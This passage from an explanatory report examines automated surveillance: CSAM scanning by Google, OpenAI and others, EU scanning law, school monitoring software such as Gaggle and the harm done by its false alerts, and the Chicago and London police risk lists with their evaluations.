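Some of this has improved. Bundling has removed many duplicates. In 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled 14.6 million files so that software can recognise them when they arrive again, and passed on more than 53,000 reports as urgent. The REPORT Act makes companies keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, so police have more time to get a warrant. NCMEC also names companies whose reports often contain too little information to use, and says three of them, Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI, improved markedly in early 2026.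 A Senate committee is investigating eight companies over poor reports, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC reports surge in child exploitation linked to AI*.

But more than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 still lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. Better forms cannot solve the problem of the two men, because a complete report about one old image contains little information about what else its owner has done. Many reports also describe nothing illegal in the country that receives them. Germany's federal police said this was true of nearly half of the roughly 206,000 reports they received through NCMEC in 2024.

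### The father who lost his Google account

In August 2022 the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill described how a false report affected a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark. In February 2021 a nurse had asked for pictures of his toddler's swollen genitals before a video appointment. Mark took them with his phone, which copied them to Google's cloud storage. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google closed his account.

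A classifier flagged the pictures, which no hash list could have contained, and a Google employee then looked at them and agreed. Mark lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number. He appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore the account. Meanwhile, the police had obtained a warrant for everything in it, including his messages, searches and location. They concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark asked the investigator to tell Google so, but the investigator said he could do nothing. Google stood by its decision even after Mark sent it the police report.

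Human review is supposed to catch such mistakes, but the reviewer saw much the same material the software had scanned, a close-up of a child's genitals, and did not see the nurse's request for it. The police reached the right conclusion because they could read the rest of Mark's messages, which was itself a serious intrusion. The company that had punished him had no obligation to accept their finding.

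Nobody knows how common such cases are. Google closed more than 270,000 accounts over CSAM in 2021. Hill found a second father, in Houston, with a nearly identical story. NCMEC included both men's sons in the 4,260 potential new victims it reported to the authorities that year, so two false alarms were counted as successes.

### What child-protection bodies say in favour of scanning

NCMEC and similar organisations still have a strong case for scanning. Children seldom report abuse themselves. Of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 5,700 came directly from a victim. An abused child may be too young to understand what is happening, or may live with the abuser. In such cases, an image in somebody's email may be the only evidence anyone outside the home ever sees.

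Scanning also helps victims whose abuse ended long ago. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. Hash matching lets companies remove such copies without a person looking at each one, and it reveals nothing about the images that don't match. Defenders often compare it to a spam filter.

They argue that classifiers are necessary too, because a hash list contains only images that someone has already found. A new image is more likely to show a child whose abuse is continuing. Text scanning might stop some offenders before any image exists. This matters most with sextortion, in which the offender obtains a sexual picture and then threatens to publish it. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, and knows of at least three dozen American boys who have killed themselves after becoming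 victims.

The best evidence of what happens without scanning comes from Europe, where companies lost their legal basis for scanning messages in December 2020. Reports concerning EU countries then fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. A large share of the reports therefore depended on scanning, but the fall does not measure how many children went unprotected, because many reports concern old images or produce no result. It is still a problem for proposals to allow only targeted searches, because police need a reason to suspect someone before they can target them, and scanning often supplies it.

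### From email to chatbots

AI companies have adopted all these methods. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says that some users upload abuse images to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description, while others try to get it to produce sexual role-play or stories about minors. The company checks uploads with hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection charity. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds that OpenAI's own classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. A person writing a story with a chatbot may therefore face the same kind of scrutiny as someone who messages a child.

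NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them after searching data for training AI models. None of Amazon's reports contained anything the police could act on, and they put no identifiable person under supervision, so the total is misleading. Of the rest, about 182,000 concerned people who had AI-generated abuse images, or who had used or tried to use AI to make or alter such images. Another 133,000 were too vague to show what part AI had played.

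OpenAI's own reports have grown enormously. They are separate from its referrals to the police over threats of violence.

| January to June | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the CyberTipline | 947 | 75,027 | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content reported | 3,252 | 74,559 | 126,226 |
| Pieces of content per report | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and are not counts of people. OpenAI says it may file several reports on one user and report the same image more than once, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases.

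Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, because the average report used to contain several pieces and now contains about one. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over the same period, which alone would have raised the amount of content from 3,252 pieces to about 13,000. The actual figure was nearly six times that.

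OpenAI has attributed the increase to its growing popularity, to new ways of uploading images, and to its investment in late 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports. If people uploaded more images, the same rules would catch more of them. If OpenAI started reviewing flags it used to leave unread, the net did widen, though perhaps only to where it should have been already. OpenAI may also have lowered a threshold.

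In the following year, by contrast, reports per user fell by about a quarter. Reports rose by 69%, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 400 million in February 2025 to about 900 million in February 2026. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover all of OpenAI's services and the user figures cover only ChatGPT, but it does not suggest that the net was still widening.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many people it reported, how many images it scanned, and how many reports began with a hash match, an image classifier or a text classifier. It would also need to say when it changed its thresholds. The best test would be to run its 2024 software and settings on a sample of uploads from 2026. Any difference from the 2026 software's results on the same uploads would be due to the software, not the users.

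### A more precise classifier

OpenAI has already made a comparison of this kind, though for another purpose. On 16 November 2026 it released a classifier that detects abusive images and indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. It tested the classifier on images users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, and reviewers would open about 420 harmless images instead of 900.

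Results at other companies show how much the tool's precision depends on where and how a company uses it. At one, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since a reviewer may confirm that an image is abusive without a ban following, or a ban may follow without that confirmation.

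Publishing any figures is a change. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had relied on a few classifiers whose makers revealed very little about how well the classifiers worked.

A more precise tool can still widen the net. OpenAI is giving this one free to organisations it approves, and some will start scanning images they never scanned before. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that these organisations must be able to review flagged images and report to NCMEC. This should keep flags that no person has checked from reaching the police, but Mark's case shows that a human reviewer does not always help.

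OpenAI also introduced a milder penalty for some ChatGPT users who try to find abuse material. They will now see a warning and an offer of help, and lose access for 24 hours. If they persist, OpenAI may close their accounts or report them. By the substitution test, the warnings widen the net if they go to people whose requests ChatGPT would otherwise only have refused, rather than to people OpenAI would have banned. OpenAI could check this by looking at how it treated similar requests in October.

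### Apple's abandoned plan and the American courts

Public opposition stopped a large expansion of scanning that Apple announced in August 2021. iPhones would have compared photographs with a list of hashes before uploading them to Apple's cloud storage. Nobody at Apple would have seen anything until an account had about 30 matches, and the company estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account in a given year at one in a trillion.

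Apple had dealt with false matches, but its critics worried more about function creep. They feared that once every iPhone could check its owner's photographs against a list, a government might demand that Apple add political images to the list. Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. It later accepted the critics' argument and warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences".

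Apple's decision has probably allowed some abusers to escape notice. Apple sent 267 reports to the CyberTipline in 2023, while Google sent about 1.5 million, and Apple's customers are unlikely to offend so much less often than Google's. As a limit on scanning, the decision also depends entirely on Apple, which could reverse it.

American courts have restricted what the police may do with a report, but not the scanning. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Wilson* that the police had needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched, because no Google employee had looked at them. A company can remove the need for a warrant by having an employee open the file first, so the ruling may lead to company employees looking at more private pictures.

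### The European permission that expired

In the European Union, companies need a legal basis to scan messages. A 2002 directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and when it began to cover messaging apps and web-based email in December 2020, companies lost their legal basis for voluntary scanning. The EU restored that basis in 2021 with a temporary exemption, which lawmakers extended in 2024 until 3 April 2026.

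According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission proposed extending the permission for another two years, and the member states' governments agreed. The European Parliament wanted a much narrower exemption. Talks failed on 16 March, Parliament rejected the extension ten days later, and the permission expired.

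Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, called in June for another attempt, and the governments sent the proposal back for a second reading, although Parliament had already rejected it. The Council described this step as "without precedent". It also made the proposal harder to reject, because opponents at a second reading need a majority of all members, including those who are absent, rather than just a majority of those voting, as at a first reading. If they fall short, the governments' text can become law.

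Parliament did use the second reading to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that it dropped its earlier demand for a role for judges. The governments accepted the amended text in July, and the permission now runs until 3 April 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

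The scanning thus lost its legal authorisation for more than three months when the measure expired. The expiry date also gave Parliament some bargaining power, because companies would have no permission to scan if lawmakers did nothing. Parliament's gains were modest, since companies generally cannot scan encrypted messages on their servers anyway. Excluding those messages mainly blocks a future expansion, such as scanning on the phone before encryption. The measure was meant to last three years but will have lasted almost seven, apart from the gap. An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide again, but without a permanent replacement they are under heavy pressure to renew the measure.

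Under the new text's preamble, published by the Council of the EU, software should also scan text only for patterns that give concrete reasons for suspicion, and should not work out what a conversation is about. Companies should have a complaints procedure for people whose innocent content they have removed or reported. A European in Mark's position could at least cite this rule, though the company might still not reverse its decision.

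### The permanent regulation

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. Parliament rejected this power in 2023, and the governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own version in November 2025. Negotiators have provisionally agreed that the law will not require companies to decrypt messages or create access to encrypted ones. This is so far the clearest case of European lawmakers narrowing a scanning plan.

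Parliament and the Council still disagree about voluntary scanning. In June the Council's presidency proposed to make it permanent, extend it to hosting services such as cloud storage, and let national authorities suspend it. Parliament wants searches of private messages limited to known images and to particular users, with a judge's permission. That would rule out the classifiers and text scanning, which make the most mistakes but are also the methods most likely to find a child whose abuse is new.

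*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported on 26 November that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, hoped for a deal on 8 December. According to a German diplomatic document, the presidency was considering approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups directly, bypassing most of Parliament's negotiators. The presidency denied having contacted the leaders. One negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, argued that any text permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would not survive in court. Even the temporary regulation's preamble describes permanent "general and indiscriminate monitoring" as interfering with the right to confidential communication. There is no permanent scanning law yet, so no EU court has ruled on one.

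On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, urged the Irish government to reach agreement "without delay", as O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028 if the talks fail. An agreement on the presidency's terms would remove the expiry date for voluntary scanning, so opponents would need a new law or a court ruling to end it.

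## Software that watches pupils' accounts and chats

Nine in ten American secondary school teachers say their school monitors what pupils do online. The software scans searches, emails, essays and chats for signs that a child may hurt themselves or someone else. Pupils usually have to use the account the school provides, so they can't avoid scanning by changing email provider as an adult could. In the district with the best public records, most alerts were false alarms. No independent study has shown whether the remaining alerts save lives.

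### From an essay to an alert

Gaggle, one of the largest companies, covers more than 5.8 million pupils in over 1,500 school districts, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026). A school gives the company access to pupils' accounts, or installs software on its laptops or in their browsers. When the software finds a worrying passage, it sends the school an alert with the passage and the pupil's name.

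Monitoring software can also catch text that a pupil deletes. At a Florida school that was trying out a rival product, Lightspeed Alert, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher and then erased it. A pupil told the Associated Press that someone came for them about five minutes later (Lurye 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*).

Companies differ in whether their staff check a flag before the school sees it. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies selling such products in the United States in early 2024. Only six said that their own staff reviewed flags. Where the company has no reviewers, the first person to judge a flag may be a head teacher reading it on a phone late at night. Company websites are marketing, however, and may leave things out. The paper lists Gaggle among the companies without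 a review team, but a local newspaper in Kansas describes Gaggle's product as combining AI with human review.

The school usually decides whom to tell about an alert. Six companies also offered parents access to their child's alerts, and four gave each pupil a "wellness" or "risk" score. Gaggle and another company, Netsweeper, said they contacted the police "as needed" after hours. According to EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the software, schools often pass alerts to police officers because the schools have too few mental health staff.

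### From blocking pornography to looking for suicide risk

Federal law requires schools to filter the web, which they can do without recording who tried to open a blocked page. GoGuardian, another large company, started with filters meant to keep pupils away from pornography. Then a pupil at a school testing its software died by suicide, and an administrator asked whether better monitoring could have prevented the death. According to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018), GoGuardian responded with a system that looked for signs of self-harm. The first version matched keywords and produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, so the company added AI.

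This was function creep, and it also widened the net, because a tool that had blocked pages now reported children by name. Schools had good reasons to want it. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) notes that suicide is the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 14, and that schools are short of psychologists and counsellors. Government grants may have helped too, since six of the 14 companies explained on their websites how to apply for them to pay for the software.

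The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights campaign group, has tracked the spread of monitoring through surveys. For *Hand in hand*, it surveyed nationally representative samples of 806 teachers, 1,030 pupils and 1,018 parents online between June and August 2025. It found that 89% of teachers said their school monitored pupils' activity. The figure was 84% in 2020/21 and has been 88% or 89% every year since, so monitoring has almost stopped spreading to new schools, probably because few are left without it. Only half of parents knew that their child's school monitored pupils.

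Monitoring hours have also grown. Twelve of the 14 companies offered monitoring around the clock. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% told CDT that it continued outside school hours and 29% that it covered pupils' own devices. A child whose only computer belongs to the school is more exposed to monitoring than a classmate with another at home. Schools may also punish pupils for what they find. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) discusses *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, in which a pupil was punished for an email draft written off campus.

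### What the alerts led to in three districts

The most detailed figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained alert data through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One pupil said Gaggle had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health".

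About a third of the alerts therefore concerned a real issue. That is high precision for a system looking for rare dangers, but officials did not consider all of these cases dangerous. They said the software had detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even 60 such threats in the same ten months would be only 5% of the alerts.

In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, officers told the school board that the district's safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. These had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, about one for every seven alerts. The Act is a state law that lets the authorities have someone's mental health examined against their will if the person may be dangerous to themselves or others.

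Some of those 72 children might otherwise have died. Others might have accepted help voluntarily if a parent or counsellor had noticed first, and some may never have been in danger. Nobody can tell how many belong in each group without knowing what the examinations found and what happened to the children afterwards. A mistake can do harm, since Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

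In Vancouver, Washington, monitoring software raised alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a single year, about 10% of the school district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four pupils. These figures come from Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a copy of an investigation by *The Seattle Times* and the Associated Press. One girl had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

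Polk County's total works out at about one alert a year for every 800 pupils. Polk's safety programme probably received only the most serious alerts, since children in Vancouver are unlikely to be so much more troubled than Polk's. If so, the two totals measure different things.

A counsellor in Vancouver defended the false alarms because they let her meet pupils she didn't know. These meetings may well help some of the pupils, but they are also net-widening of the kind Cohen described.

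Alerts can also expose pupils' documents to strangers. Newsday reports that journalists accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents through a records request, and that anyone with the link could read them. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff who get an alert at night can respond quickly.

### What teachers and pupils report

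National surveys suggest that schools often use the software for discipline. CDT surveyed 1,008 teachers, 860 pupils and 1,606 parents online in May and June 2022, according to K-12 Dive. At schools with monitoring, 78% of teachers said it had flagged pupils for discipline and 59% said pupils had been punished as a result, according to LA School Report. Only 47% said the school used it to identify pupils at risk of self-harm, and 45% to identify violent threats. 44% knew of a pupil who had been contacted by police because of the monitoring. According to EdSurge's *Surveillance Tools Are Supposed To Keep Students Safe* (2022), 37% said the police received alerts after hours.

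CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) concludes that monitoring "starts with student safety but ends with discipline". Its survey only partly supports this, because it counts teachers who know of a case rather than pupils affected. If the police visit one child and all 60 teachers at the school hear about it, all 60 will say yes. Teachers are also more likely to hear about a suspension than about a suicide alert, which a counsellor would normally keep confidential. The survey therefore probably understates how often schools use the software to protect pupils.

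Black and Hispanic pupils were more likely than white pupils to say that monitoring had led to discipline for them or someone else at their school (48% and 55%, compared with 41%). The software may treat them differently, or they may attend stricter schools. CDT found that the harms it tracks levelled off or declined slightly between 2024 and 2025.

### A joke in Tennessee

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

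Gaggle's software picked up the message, and the police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit against the school system, officers questioned and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

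Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. An official who thought the girl was joking would have taken a legal risk by not telling the police.

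The law can lead to arrests without any software. ProPublica describes an autistic 11-year-old in Chattanooga whom other pupils reported after he answered, on someone else's behalf, a question about a school shooting. His school agreed to pay the family $100,000. In the Fairview case, without the software, the police would probably have heard of the joke only if one of the girl's friends had reported it. The software extended a strict law to conversations that adults would not normally have seen.

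### Questions to chatbots

Schools now also monitor pupils' conversations with AI systems. On 26 September 2025 a 13-year-old boy in DeLand, Florida, used a school laptop to ask ChatGPT "How to kill my friend in the middle of class". The monitoring software Gaggle alerted the police officer assigned to the school, who arrested the boy, according to Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* (2025). The boy said he was joking about a friend who had annoyed him.

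The school's software sent the alert straight to the police, separately from any notice ChatGPT might send to a parent. That is hard to reconcile with Patterson's account of how Gaggle should work. Still, the same arrangement may have prevented a shooting elsewhere in the county. FOX 35 Orlando's *2 Florida students accused of school threats blamed them on bullying* reports that a 15-year-old typed on his school laptop that he would bring a gun and shoot another pupil. An officer detained him before he got on the bus home. If he meant it, leaving the alert for a counsellor to read on Monday could have been too late.

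Monitoring pupils' chatbot conversations mainly makes the net stronger, in Cohen's sense, because schools were already watching them. But it may reveal much more about them. EdTech Magazine's *The Hidden Side of Student AI Use* (2026) notes that chatbots can feel like a safe outlet, so pupils may tell them things they would never put in an email.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot, provided by some schools, that screens everything a pupil types for signs of self-harm, violence, abuse or harassment. If it detects a risk, it first asks the pupil whether it has understood correctly. A pupil who says no is not referred immediately, but a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. If the pupil confirms a serious problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is, suggests a helpline and helps to write a safety plan, and the system notifies school staff.

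Asking the pupil first could clear up many misunderstandings before they reach a head teacher. However, pupils may learn that saying yes alerts the school. Those who most want to hide their plans have the strongest reason to say no, so the clinician's check matters most for them.

### Whether monitoring saves lives

Companies and schools defend the software. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems argues it helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". A member of Lawrence's school board defended Gaggle as a trade-off "for the greater good". The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that one company credits such efforts with reducing pupil suicides to zero for four years.

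A record of no suicides is weaker evidence for the software than it seems, because suicide is rare. Suppose that 5 in 100,000 pupils die by suicide each year. A district with 10,000 pupils would expect two deaths in four years, and about one in seven such districts would have none by chance. Hundreds of districts use the software, so some would have no suicides even if it had no effect.

Individual rescues are stronger evidence, because a counsellor who finds a child with a plan and the means to carry it out has good reason to think the alert mattered. But the companies' totals count alerts rather than rescues. Gaggle reported more than 235,000 alerts about self-harm and violence in 2020/21, according to District Administration, and the Lawrence figures show that many alerts can be false alarms.

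The most thorough independent review is *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), for which researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, interviewed parents, advocates, school staff and others. K-12 Dive reports that the researchers thought the tools could help prevent suicide, though interviewees worried about privacy, weak oversight and the lack of research on accuracy. Such interviews can't measure the tools' effect on deaths. According to The Independent, RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, so EFF goes too far when it says the study shows that monitoring may do more harm than good.

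Another study, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used data from Bark, whose free school tools cover more than 5 million children. It examined whether online warning signs precede suicidal behaviour. Such a link would help a company decide whom to flag, but it would not show that flagging a child prevents suicidal behaviour.

A large enough trial could show whether monitoring prevents suicides. At an assumed rate of 5 per 100,000 a year, about 290 of the 5.8 million pupils Gaggle covers would die by suicide each year. If a random half of a group that size were monitored for two years, and monitoring prevented one death in five, that half would have about 58 fewer deaths than the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Withdrawing the software from schools that already use it would be hard to justify if it might be saving lives,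 but a company could randomise the order in which new districts receive it.

### Changed settings, a cancelled contract and a lawsuit

The Lawrence school district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle for monitoring software in 2023. After the software wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity, officials changed its settings to reduce false alerts. Student journalists then persuaded the district to exempt their files. The exemption protected their sources but did not cover other pupils.

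In August 2025 nine current and former pupils sued the district, arguing that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. The contract had ended by then, and the district did not renew it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*.

The district kept monitoring pupils, however. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reports that it had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods. The district says it uses the software only within Google's email, documents and storage, to look for self-harm, violence and inappropriate images. That may produce fewer alerts, but the software still covers pupils' accounts, and O'Daffer and colleagues found no sign that ManagedMethods has people to review its flags.

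The district argued in court that the software had not restricted speech because it "merely flagged" material, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. That is hard to reconcile with the system's automatic deletion of the photography class's pictures from the pupils' Google accounts. The pupils could prove the mistake only because some had kept copies. They also allege that Gaggle seized a boy's email to his own parents in April 2025, according to Kautsch's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco*.

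So far the pupils have won only on access to information. A federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the district had broken the state's open records law by failing to answer their requests about the switch, and in July she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. The constitutional case was still going on at the end of September, according to Schneider (2026), *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*. In Texas, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, made a similar attempt to obtain records about school monitoring, but a trial court sided with a school district there in March 2026.

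A narrower reform would require a counsellor or head teacher to read every flag before the police receive it, unless someone's life is in immediate danger. That would have given someone at the DeLand school a chance to talk to the boy first. It would have made less difference in Tennessee, because the law required the school to report threats of mass violence however it learned of them.

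## Risk lists that courts and regulators cut back

A risk score is a number or category that predicts what a person will do or become and is used to decide how to treat them. Governments were scoring people before AI companies began scoring their users. The police in Chicago and London listed people they expected to commit violence or suffer it, and the Dutch government linked tax, welfare and other records to find possible fraudsters. All three systems have closed, but London's police replaced theirs with another, and Dutch officials reportedly went on running similar checks.

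### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012, Chicago's police started using statistical models to predict who would be involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models with the help of $3.8 million in federal grants.

The first version of the Strategic Subject List was based on a single idea, that people arrested with a future murder victim are at higher risk of being murdered themselves. For each person, the model counted co-arrests with such victims and indirect links to them through a shared acquaintance. It covered five years and gave recent links more weight.

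In March 2013 headquarters sent the commanders of the city's 22 police districts a list of 426 people, with almost no guidance on how to use it. Most commanders told their officers to visit the people on the list, or to talk to them if they happened to see them. The people listed already had an average of about 19 arrests each, so in Cohen's terms the pilot strengthened the net more than it widened it.

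By July 2018 the police had scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). That is more than 900 times the number on the original list, but it counts everyone with a score, whereas the list left out thousands of people the researchers had scored in 2013. The main change was that every police officer could now look up the scores on an internal dashboard.

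The later models scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, for any offence, so even an arrest for speeding could give someone a score. The models took account of age, arrests for violence or weapons, and whether the person had been shot or assaulted. Version 5 also used drug arrests and gang membership. Although the system was partly meant to protect victims, it could not score people who had been shot but never arrested, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they arrested.

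### What RAND found

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND. The police would not let them choose at random who went on the list, but headquarters had left off some people who scored as high as people on it, which gave the researchers a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim, and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, criminal record and score. The weighted group carried as much statistical information as about 273 people.

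Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Citywide homicides fell by about four a month more than the long-term trend implied. But the researchers found a drop at least as large when they moved the list's start date to any of the six previous months, so the fall had begun before the list existed.

A list of this size could hardly have changed the city's total anyway. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list, so saving all three would have lowered the total by less than 1%.

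The one significant difference the evaluation found was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have provoked violence somehow, or the police may have used it to look for suspects, as police staff told the researchers they did. Listed people's more frequent contact with officers did not account for the extra arrests, which also suggests that detectives were working from the list itself. If so, this was function creep, because a model built to predict who would be killed was being used to find suspects.

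The result rests on only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. For four of the nine, the police data did not show when the shooting happened. Some or all of the arrests may have been correct, in which case the list helped solve crimes even though it prevented none.

When RAND published its findings, the police announced that they were already using version 5. The Illinois researchers reported that the model had improved greatly, and that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is impressive for such a rare event, but a commander with a better prediction still has to work out what to do about it. Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5.

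### The inspector general and the end of the grant

The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. About 16% of those with a score were confirmed gang members, but one commander put the figure at about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought it was 100%.

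The scores were also shared more widely than senior police staff realised. The county sheriff had access under a signed agreement, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them, though staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see them. From 2015 officers also wrote scores into arrest reports. An arrest raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the case. A high score could lead to an official warning, after which a new arrest might bring harsher charges. The inspector general did not count how many people this happened to.

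The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, almost three months before the inspector general published these findings. The grant had run out in September, the police had made no plan to fund the system themselves, and they had never obtained the algorithm from the university. They had told the inspector general in August that they meant to close it, so the review may have influenced them, but the lack of money is enough to explain the closure. The warning scheme continued after the scores ended, since officers could refer people to it for other reasons.

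### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012 in response to the 2011 riots. Each borough kept its own list of gang members, and headquarters combined the lists. According to the force's website, officers needed reliable intelligence from more than one source that a person belonged to a gang before adding them. They did not need a conviction. Officers graded each person red, amber or green according to evidence of violence, access to weapons, or danger from other gangs.

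Membership and violence were separate questions, so a person could be on the Matrix with a harm score of zero. According to the *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), the list grew from 3,331 people in autumn 2013 to 3,783 in autumn 2017. By then 64%, or about 2,400 people, had the lowest grade, green.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law in Britain, began investigating in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns. In November 2018 it ordered the police to make changes. According to Local Government Lawyer, a trade publication, it found that some boroughs had shared the whole list with other bodies without separating high-risk people from low-risk ones. Others kept informal lists of people they had officially removed, and continued to monitor them.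 It also found that users of the Matrix had trouble telling victims from offenders.

The Matrix mattered outside policing because councils, housing associations and education authorities could receive it. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix* (2018), the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, warned that people could lose access to services merely because they were on it. She gave no figure for how many had lost a home or a college place.

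The police replied that the Matrix saved lives. They pointed to 7,000 people whose offending rose before officers listed them, fell sharply while they were on the list, and kept falling after they left it. This is weak evidence without a comparison group like RAND's, because officers tend to add people when their behaviour is at its worst, and many would have calmed down anyway. Also, about a third of those on the Matrix in 2017 were in custody, where they had little chance to offend.

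The case for having some kind of list was stronger. MOPAC linked gangs to 81% of the shootings in 2021 in which someone was hit. The Mayor of London called the Matrix "a necessary enforcement tool" even as he announced that the police had removed hundreds of people from it.

The other main complaint was about race. Of the people under 25 on the Matrix in 2021, 76% were Black, compared with 22% of Londoners that age and 69% of those facing proceedings for robbery. MOPAC calculated that a Black person was 1.9 times as likely to be listed as someone with a similar offending history, age and sex. The model behind this figure explained only 30% of the variation in who was on the Matrix, so factors it left out may account for part of the gap.

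### How the Matrix shrank

The regulator objected to how the police kept and shared the list, not to the list itself. The police stopped sending out lists, then resumed under formal agreements. Twelve of the 32 boroughs had signed one by January 2021, according to MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021). The police also reviewed everyone graded green and removed 488 people. They kept many of the others on the list after finding new evidence of gang membership. The regulator was satisfied and lifted its order in February 2020.

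By December 2021 the Matrix listed 1,933 people, 49% below its peak in August 2017. MOPAC's figures suggest that the police shrank the list mainly by adding fewer people, although announcements usually emphasised the removals.

| Average per year | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 to May 2017 | about 860 | about 790 |
| June 2018 to December 2021 | about 310 | about 670 |

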